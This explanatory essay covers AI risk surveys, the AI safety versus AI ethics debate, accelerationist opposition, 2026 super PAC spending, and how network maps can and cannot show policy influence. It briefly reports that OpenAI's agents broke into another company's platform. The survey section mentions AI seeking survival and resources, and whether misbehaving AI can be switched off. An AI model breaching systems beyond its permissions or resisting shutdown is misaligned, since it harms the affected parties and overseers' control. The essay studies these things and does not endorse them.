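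That objection is out of date, because it is no longer speculative that AI can outperform experts at difficult intellectual work or do serious damage its developers did not intend. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's platform.

The step from there to extinction is still speculative because it requires further claims, such as that a system would try to take power from humans and that nobody could stop it. Recent events make these claims more plausible, but there is still no way to calculate their probability. More capable systems also add to the harms that AI ethics researchers study, since a system that can do a day's skilled work can replace the worker.

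Forecasters think serious harm from AI is likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought extinction was much less likely than AI specialists did. They may still think so, because expecting an event that kills 50 people doesn't imply expecting extinction.

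### What surveys of AI experts show

The most widely quoted estimate comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that worries about risks from advanced AI. The group contacted about 20,000 researchers, and fewer than 3,000 replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2%, which is above the median because a minority gave much higher figures.

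Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they used four different questions, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This suggests that the exact wording made little difference, but it does not show how Dietterich and the others who declined would have answered.

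To find out why experts disagree, Field asked them how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

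The gap was larger on whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Similarly, people who know the vocabulary of astrology are more likely to believe in it, but that isn't evidence for astrology. A third factor, such as working in AI safety, could also explain both familiarity and concern. About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, who need to know AI safety terms for their work and have usually chosen it because they are worried. Most of these researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the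 survey.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better suited to finding a cause. Respondents answered the same questions before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were about the dangers of technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading a few pages may also change people's views less than years of study would.

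Most respondents did agree on one point. Whatever they thought of extinction, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### The critique over race

Silva and Oduro object to how AI safety researchers decide what counts as a catastrophe. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he were all of humanity. In their view, AI safety researchers make the same mistake when they call a threat to everyone a catastrophe but class severe harm to Black people as bias. They also cite the TESCREAL critique, which traces the AI safety movement to eugenics.

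One study used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

The definitions account for part of these differences. A paper mainly about racial bias in a language model would normally count as ethics, and a paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the first problem and add a measure that avoids it. Of the 254 papers they found in either field that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety. Ethics researchers rarely named Black communities either, doing so in 77 papers (1.8% of their total).

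Their most persuasive examples are safety measures that cause harm. Several research teams have found that filters for toxic language, and some of the training meant to make models behave well, work badly for speakers of African American English. A filter may block a harmless message written in that dialect. The teams presented this as an ethics problem, although the fault was in a safety measure.

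Company policies have the same gap. Most AI developers' safety plans do not treat racial discrimination as a reason to restrict a model, though Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discriminatory outcomes. A company could therefore follow its plan, as SB 53 requires, even if its model discriminated, and the people harmed would have to rely on civil rights law.

### Proposals to work on shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that AI safety and AI ethics researchers start with "bridging problems", which both fields already have reasons to solve. They could then cooperate without first agreeing about longtermism or the probability of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would go further and treat research on social and catastrophic harms as one field, so that funders and officials judge each project on its merits.

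Roytburg and Miller want conferences to appoint reviewers from both fields. They think AI ethics researchers could use interpretability tools from AI safety to look for bias inside a model, and AI safety researchers could learn from the ethics field's methods for involving the public when they decide which human values a system should follow. They also propose a joint benchmark that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated different groups fairly.

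A benchmark of this kind could show when a filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks harmless messages in African American English. People would still have to decide how strict to make the filter, because a stricter one might stop more attacks but also silence more innocent people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave such conflicts for later work, along with the question of who should pay for joint research. They also warn that compromise can weaken regulation, in which case open confrontation may be more useful.

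## Political opposition and campaign spending

AI ethics researchers who reject the safety network's priorities still want governments to regulate AI companies. The network's most powerful opponents, mainly technology investors, company executives and Trump administration officials, want fewer rules. They have their own ideas, donors and posts in government.

### The accelerationist network

Some of these opponents want AI to advance as fast as possible and call themselves accelerationists. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, started online in 2022 with a name that plays on effective altruism. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued that the laws of physics favour civilisations that keep growing and using more energy, so people should not try to hold technology back. Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that AI will save lives, so slowing it down will cause deaths.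 Molly White described both effective altruism and e/acc in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* as a morass of "techno-utopianism, inflated egos, and greed".

Officials in Washington more often hear two other arguments. One is that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down. The other comes from advocates of open-source AI, who want developers to publish their models for anyone to download and modify. They fear that safety rules would make developers responsible for what others do with those models, leaving a few large companies in control of AI. The two arguments partly conflict, because a model that an American company publishes is available in China the same day. David Sacks, who warns about Chinese competition, has also defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, arguing that this will make Chinese companies depend on American technology.

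Sacks has done more than anyone to bring these ideas into government. A venture capitalist and a host of the podcast All-In, he was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency during Trump's first year back in office. When Trump signed orders to carry out his AI Action Plan in July 2025, Fortune (2025) called the day "a victory lap" for the accelerationists. Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). Its members include Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and another All-In host, David Friedberg.

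Sacks also helped weaken government testing of AI. In May 2026, Mythos, a highly capable Anthropic model, alarmed the White House enough that officials considered a 90-day review of new models. Basu reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long in such a fast-moving field. The order Trump signed in June allows up to 30 days for review. Other officials may also have wanted a shorter review, but Horizon's critics have given no example this specific of influence by any of its fellows.

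The AI safety network spent a decade training specialists who might one day advise officials. Sacks, by contrast, can speak to the president directly, so his allies' influence depends heavily on one president. Basu also reports a fear inside AI companies that people will start to see any warning about catastrophe as an attack on Trump.

### September 2026

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. In early September, Jacob Coxon's warnings about AI after resigning from Anthropic spread quickly through Washington. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then called for slower development too, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

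Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September. He phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang while Huang was being interviewed on stage at All-In's conference, told him that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax. On social media, Trump compared the fear of AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, Scribner reports.

Pentagon officials attacked effective altruism by name. The department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Under Secretary for Research and Engineering Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used similar language in February, when Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use of its models. He accused the company of cloaking itself in "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post quoted in full in *Department of War* on the Effective Altruism Forum. So the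 Pentagon's hostility to effective altruism began in a dispute over military contracts, months before the argument about slowing AI down.

*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor on 17 September, described the administration's posts as a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. The following week, a memo making the same case circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House. The adviser accused effective altruism of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare, and named Dario Amodei as one of the people who built its network. The adviser exaggerated Amodei's role but was right that his sister is married to Holden Karnofsky.

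Trump also blamed China for opposition to AI. The Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public activities, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, interprets the warning as a threat to people who protest against AI and data centres. The timing makes that plausible, but the department did not identify any protest. Meanwhile, other officials were negotiating that month's voluntary safety accord with six AI companies, so the administration was acting on some of the fears that Trump called a hoax.

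On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, but it generally lets them ask the government for new laws, even laws that would reduce competition. Courts also usually require more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Either side could cite Amodei's request, the subscribers as a sign that he wanted to coordinate and Anthropic as a sign that he thought he needed permission first.

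### The coordination charge

Sacks had been alleging broader coordination since 2025. That November he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists for Americans' distrust of AI. Eva Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt calculated that a few donors had given these groups more than $1 billion and concluded that their movement was "a top down one".

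In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Sacks once edited, made the same charge about that summer's events. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The table combines Wang's main items with claims by Sacks and others.

| Item | What is documented | What is ordinary advocacy | What is inferred |
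|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | a few people gave over $1 billion for work on existential risk | paying for research and campaigns | the money made Americans distrust AI |
| Bills in Congress | Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure; Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day; Anthropic is high on both men's lists of donors | timing a bill to the news | the donors or the network prompted the bills |
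| Employees' open letter | two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped to organise it | organising a letter | effective altruists exploited the Hugging Face break-in to gain influence |
| Guidelight's leaders | Page Hedley spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked for an EA grant-maker; Steven Adler gave to a super PAC that Anthropic indirectly helps to fund | working for a cause and donating to it | they were carrying out a wider EA plan |
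| Coxon's resignation | Coxon left Anthropic and issued public warnings | speaking to the press after leaving a job | somebody arranged the resignation |
| Humans First, a conservative campaign group | it grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, with early money from Open Philanthropy | looking for allies in both parties | it is a front for effective altruists |

Most of the documented facts come from public records or the organisations' own websites. The letter named the two non-profits that supported it, which is evidence against a secret campaign.

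The networks' ties to Congress are weaker than they look. Companies cannot give directly to candidates for Congress, so published donor rankings usually combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee. Obernolte had also opposed licences for advanced models, which made him an unlikely ally for effective altruists who wanted to slow AI down.

Some of the ties to Guidelight are even weaker evidence of coordination. Wang points out that Hedley's former employer, Longview Philanthropy, received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed about two years before Hedley became a director at Longview. Adler used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes faster technological progress. He has also publicly relayed other researchers' fears about Anthropic. If a past job proved coordination, Sacks's time at the Stanford Review would make the Review's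 article part of a campaign too.

Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Messages or payments from before the resignation would be good evidence for this claim. Coxon later spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, which makes it hard to believe that Anthropic staged the departure, although a campaign group could have encouraged it.

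The concern about Humans First is more reasonable, because conservatives who join might want to know where the group came from. Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who leads it, said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* that the arrangement with its original partners was "a great idea" in theory but failed because the left and the right operate so differently. That would explain the split, but a full list of the group's current donors would be better evidence of its independence.

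Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggested. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps shape the character of Anthropic's models, has said effective altruism is "not a theme" of the company.

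Accelerationists have run coordinated campaigns too, and some appear to have been covert. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced links in posts by more than 80 influencers to Urban Legend, a right-wing marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Many defended chip sales to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and only three promoted articles that urged caution about AI. Hardly any of the posts disclosed payment, though somebody had probably paid for them. One disclosure named Build American AI, the non-profit arm of the accelerationists' main super PAC. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks.

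The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran these campaigns, but they rarely reveal the client. Model Republic also has a side in the dispute, since it belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against OpenAI. In May 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI had also courted left-of-centre influencers. Another campaign group, the Tech Oversight Project, condemned this in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026).

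### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to look for coordination among its critics. Musk was suing to stop the company from restructuring as a more conventional business, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of the non-profits that opposed the plan. In October, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

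Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home at dinner time. OpenAI asked about any links with Musk, and also for communications about SB 53, the California bill that Encode was sponsoring. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

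Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that it was reasonable to ask who funded the group. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about his money. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's structure, though, and it is much harder to see why the company needed Encode's messages about a safety bill. A small non-profit has to pay lawyers to answer such demands even if the company never enforces them. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

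### How the super PACs work

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited money from people, companies and unions. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Lower Costs Now?* explains that super PACs can spend the money on advertisements for or against candidates but cannot give to their campaigns or coordinate with them. Super PACs must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before an election, they must report spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*.

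Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a company or non-profit that does not publish where its own money came from. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the accelerationists' network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

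The cryptocurrency industry showed in 2024 how a single industry could use super PACs. Its super PAC, Fairshake, built up a very large fund, spent tens of millions of dollars against candidates who favoured strict rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Defeating a few candidates could discourage other politicians from regulating the industry.

Leading the Future adopted this model for AI in August 2025, with about $100 million available. Its early backers included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity, according to Pixel Envy. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

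| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light regulation, with one national law that overrides state laws | stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, through a related non-profit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | more than $8.1 million against | about $15 million for |

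*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations to Public First's non-profit could not pay for election work. But Wang reports that the same non-profit supplies most of the money for one of the network's super PACs. Both accounts can be true if other donors' money pays for the campaigning. Even then, Anthropic's money would help indirectly, because covering research and lobbying would let the non-profit spend more of its other income on elections.

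### The Bores race and the general election

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025 because of his work on New York's RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that he was far behind the leading candidates at the time and that the attack boosted his campaign.

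The two networks spent about $23 million on Bores's race, nearly two-thirds of it supporting him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge's analysis of election filings gives a total of $21.3 million, which is 42% of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all primaries. The two totals differ, perhaps because they include different dates or committees.

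Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had defeated its target but had not won the seat for an opponent of regulation. It may also have hoped to deter other legislators from taking up AI, but eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress that summer. Public First had outspent Leading the Future and still lost, so neither network gained much from its spending. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had at least drawn more attention to AI.

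The networks were much more cautious in the general election. When Sledge counted in late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI that might take their jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election. It spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, the losing Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

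AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans did badly overall. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* shows that only 3% of general-election spending by SLF PAC, a large Republican group, went to winning causes, compared with 100% for WinSenate, a Democratic one. Voters may have rejected these candidates for reasons unrelated to AI money, although Graham's opponent clearly thought the connection would hurt her.

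Success rates can also overstate a group's influence. According to White's *Election results*, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together achieved their aims in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. A group that mostly backs safe incumbents will have a high success rate even if its advertisements persuade nobody. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

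### What the public thinks

In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cited in September 2026, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Many may still think extinction unlikely, since "moderate" could mean almost any probability. They may also worry more about other things. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people's fears are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the movement's rich donors usually emphasise.

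Sacks's main evidence that donors created this fear was an Ipsos survey in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the survey found similarly low figures in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), where effective altruists have spent far less. Chinese respondents to such surveys also tend to be more urban and better educated than the country's population as a whole.

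The timing does not fit his explanation well either. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in August 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. It was still about 50% in 2025, although Open Philanthropy had greatly increased its spending on AI safety by then. Pew asked about AI in general, so fear of extinction could have changed without affecting the answers. Campaigns may also have influenced people who already worried about AI, but these figures give little reason to think that donors created the distrust.

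There is no good evidence that the administration's attacks on effective altruism changed public opinion in either direction. Nolan and Forlini observed that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began, but the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's warnings and the companies' own calls for a slowdown had also happened within the previous few months, and any of these could have caused the increase. A survey that questioned the same people before and after 14 September would provide better evidence, especially if it compared Trump's supporters with everyone else.

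On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Many people object to data centres because of electricity prices, water use and noise, so a vote against one is weak evidence that the voter fears AI will cause human extinction.

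## What network maps can and cannot show about influence

David Sacks and the Stanford Review based their claims of coordination on lists of who had funded or employed whom. Critics of the AI industry use the same method. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) attributes much of the backlash to industry insiders and political groups. Such lists, and the network maps drawn from them, can identify who had an opportunity to influence a decision, but other evidence is needed to show that they did. Many links on a typical map also join groups that have never dealt with each other.

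### Turning a table of grants into a map

Suppose a researcher has a table with a row for each grantee, a column for each funder, and a 1 wherever the funder paid the grantee.

| | Funder X | Funder Y |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 1 | 1 |
| Think tank B | 1 | 1 |
| Fellowship C | 0 | 1 |

To draw a map of the grantees, the researcher counts how many funders each pair has in common. A and B share two, while C shares one with each of them. The map leaves out the funders and shows all three grantees as connected. Mathematically, the researcher has multiplied the table by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped). Network researchers call the result a projection.

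If a map links every two groups that share a funder, a funder with 40 grantees produces 780 links (40 × 39 ÷ 2), even if no two of them have ever met. Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. If each went to a different group, those grants would produce 25,425 links.

Domagalski, Neal and Sagan (2019), in *backbone*, warn that a projection looks tightly clustered even if the original table is random. A later paper on the same software, *backbone* (2022), gives an example in which a random table produces a map that links everyone to everyone else. A projection also hides how many others share the event or funder that links a pair. Domagalski and colleagues point out that two people at the same small party are more likely to know each other than two people at the same large gathering. Similarly, a funder's only two grantees are more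 likely to have a real relationship than two of Coefficient Giving's many grantees.

### Weights, dates and joint work

Researchers who study co-authorship have the same problem. *Who is the best connected scientist?* (Newman, 2004) notes that a physics paper with 1,000 authors implies 499,500 acquaintances, which probably do not all exist. Newman therefore divides the strength of each link by the number of other authors on the paper. With 40 grantees, each link would have a weight of 1/39. The table applies this and other rules to the same 40 grantees, using invented dates and projects.

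| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Link every pair that shares the funder | 780 links |
| Give each link a weight of 1/39 | 780 links with a total weight of 20 |
| Link only groups funded in the same years, if 20 had grants in 2016–2018 and the other 20 in 2023–2025 | 380 links |
| Link only groups that worked together, if 12 pairs did | 12 links |

Joint work is the strictest of these rules, but even co-authors may be strangers. Pepe (2011), in *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks*, asked researchers at a Californian centre which of their colleagues they knew in person. Of 1,747 pairs of co-authors, 613 had no recorded acquaintance, though only 49% of the researchers responded, so some of those pairs probably knew each other. The survey also found 4,805 pairs of acquaintances, and a map of joint papers would have missed about three-quarters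 of them because they had no joint paper in the centre's records.

Statistical methods can also remove weak links. Domagalski and colleagues describe one in which a computer repeatedly shuffles the table without changing each grantee's number of funders or each funder's number of grantees. It keeps a link only if the two grantees share more funders than they usually would by chance. But if all 40 grantees have the same single funder, every shuffle gives the same table, so the method removes all 780 links. Another method might keep some of them. *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model* (2021) concludes that there is no "true" version of the pruned network, only the version each method produces.

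### Errors and omissions in the records

A map can also be wrong because of how grants are recorded. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $23,153,562 to the Effective Ventures Foundation that was for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and one of $1,134,769 to an organisation called Obelus that was for the magazine Asterisk. A researcher who used only the recipients' names would miss both projects. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that its totals may count some money twice, because some funders give to other funders that pass the money on.

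Job records often lack dates. AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety, lists 7,982 positions, very few of which started after 2022. It gives no start date for 1,237 of them and no end date for 5,819, though some of the latter may have been current when they were recorded. It places Paul Christiano at nine organisations, including OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. A map that ignored dates would show 36 links between those organisations based on his career alone. It would also omit his later job at the US government's AI institute, which has more to do with policy than any of the nine.

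Mapmakers also decide what to count. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's earlier map of the field, published in Techdirt in 2023, showed half a billion dollars of EA funding for work on existential risk. It excluded grants for work on fairness, privacy and jobs. That was reasonable for measuring existential-risk spending, but it means the map cannot show whether funding for other AI causes was equally concentrated. Wang counts accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum as ties to the movement, although anyone can open one.

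Long chains of ties are even weaker evidence of influence. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) connects METR, the AI evaluation group, to the US government because METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the government. The same reasoning would connect the government to anyone who has worked with a publicly funded university.

### Degree and betweenness

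Centrality measures rank the members of a network by their position. Degree is the number of ties a member has. Betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other members that pass through a member. If a pair has two equally short paths, each counts as half.

In a hypothetical network with six members, a funder has given grants to a research group, a journalism programme and a fellowship. The fellowship has placed someone in the office of a member of Congress who sits on a committee.

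| | Degree | Betweenness | Betweenness if the research group also briefs the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | 3 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Fellowship | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Congressional office | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Research group | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Journalism programme | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Committee | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Readers can check the fellowship's first score by counting the paths that pass through it. The funder and its other two grantees are on one side, and the office and committee are on the other, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 paths.

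The funder's degree of 3 means that it has paid three groups. It has the highest betweenness, but it may never have introduced those groups to each other. The fellowship has only two ties, yet every recorded path from the funder's grantees to Congress goes through it. That makes it a sensible place to look for influence, though the fellow may spend the year on routine work such as answering letters. A high degree for the congressional office may only mean that many people want something from it. The office's power comes mainly from the member's vote, which neither measure includes.

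Newman interprets betweenness as control over the flow of information. This makes some sense for scientists who write papers together, but it is doubtful here because grants, jobs and committee seats are such different ties.

The last column shows how much one tie can change the scores. If the research group's staff also brief the office directly, the fellowship's betweenness falls from 6 to 2. People seldom keep public records of briefings and friendships, so a map can miss such a tie and make an organisation look indispensable. Even a very high score may mean little without a comparison, as Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authors showed by shuffling labels.

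### Process tracing

To show influence, a researcher needs evidence that a decision would probably have been different without a particular person or group. One way to find this evidence is process tracing, which means reconstructing the decision from drafts, emails, meeting records and interviews, and testing rival explanations against this material. Timing matters because a proposal cannot have influenced a draft that officials had already finished.

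A single document can be stronger evidence of influence than a long list of former jobs, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a think tank supplied a clause in a bill and that congressional staff wrote it themselves. The reader then learns that a former employee of the think tank works in the congressional office. If the chance of this is 60% when the think tank supplied the clause and 40% when it did not, the probability that the think tank supplied it rises only to 60%. Suppose the reader instead finds an email from the think tank that contains the clause and predates the first draft. If the chance of finding such an email is 30% when the think tank supplied the clause and 1% when it did not, the probability rises to about 97%.

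Journalists have done parts of this for AI policy. Politico had evidence from inside RAND about its role in President Biden's executive order, which is much stronger evidence than a list of grants. Successive drafts of the order, showing who added the reporting rule and when, would be better still. Basu's report on Trump's 2026 order gives a useful sequence of events, in which Trump shortened the planned review of new models after David Sacks and others objected. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico's investigation of the Horizon fellows, documents salaries and placements, but these cannot support the claim in its headline.

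### Comparing offices and texts

Researchers can use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without a fellow. Suppose congressional offices with Horizon fellows went from an average of two AI bills a year to five, while offices that wanted a fellow but did not get one went from two to four. Looking only at the offices with fellows would suggest that a fellow adds three bills a year. Subtracting the increase of two in the other offices gives an estimated effect of one extra bill a year.

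The comparison would still have problems. Fellows may prefer offices that are about to act on AI. There are also few offices, so chance could easily hide a modest effect. A fellow might also greatly improve a bill without changing the number of bills. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner based its case on such a comparison, so their lists of placements don't show how large any effect was.

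Claims about election spending need a comparison too. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that two super PACs hostile to the AI industry won all 11 of their contests against candidates, counting one candidate twice because both groups opposed him. But most of the targets were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year. Gage therefore warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are "hard to separate". Comparing the targets with similar Republicans whom the groups did not oppose would help separate them.

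Researchers can also compare the text of a bill with earlier proposals. An unusual phrase or a shared mistake is good evidence of borrowing, while a standard legal phrase is hardly evidence. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Biden's order shared with *Frontier AI Regulation* is somewhere in between. Officials may have taken it from the paper, or both may have wanted a round number above the largest models of the time. Even copied wording does not prove that a proposal changed the outcome, because a legislator may borrow text for something they had already decided to do.

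*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compares AI policy texts by how strongly they emphasise five goals, such as national security and civil rights. Two bills could score alike without sharing a sentence, so this method shows similar priorities but is little help in tracing who wrote what. California publishes the amended versions of its bills, so researchers could compare SB 1047 and SB 53 line by line with the network's earlier proposals.

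### The usual bias of each kind of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | Usual bias |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | motives and private discussions | people misremember events and may exaggerate or play down their own part |
| Ethnography | habits and unwritten rules | the places a researcher can enter may not be typical |
| Co-authorship data | who published together, and when | misses unpublished work, including most advice to officials |
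| Grant records | who paid whom, and how much | miss donors who publish nothing; make grantees look connected |
| Investigative reporting | conduct that somebody wanted to hide | favours striking cases and sources with a grievance |
| Insiders' accounts | details that nobody else knows | insiders claim credit in front of funders and deny it in front of critics |

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues began their study with the FTX Future Fund's grants, so they were more likely to find people one donor had chosen. Apolline Taillandier and colleagues interviewed donors and researchers, and learned of doubts and intuitions that no grant database records. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an insider's attempt to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending. The insider relied almost entirely on public information, which is easy for others to check but favours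 organisations with informative websites.

Combining methods helps most when their biases differ. If a think tank tells its donors that it shaped a rule, and an official who dislikes the think tank complains that it did, the claim is more credible than if two of the think tank's employees had made it.

### Allowing for an author's own ties

Many people who write about these networks work for one side or take its money. Johnston belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns against OpenAI. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which opposes what it calls the "censorship industry", compares AI safety groups to that industry. Gage's spending figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

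Viewers may not notice when a campaign group has paid for what they watch. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the AI safety group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular YouTube series SciShow, and that the episode received 1.8 million views. The videos on ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026.

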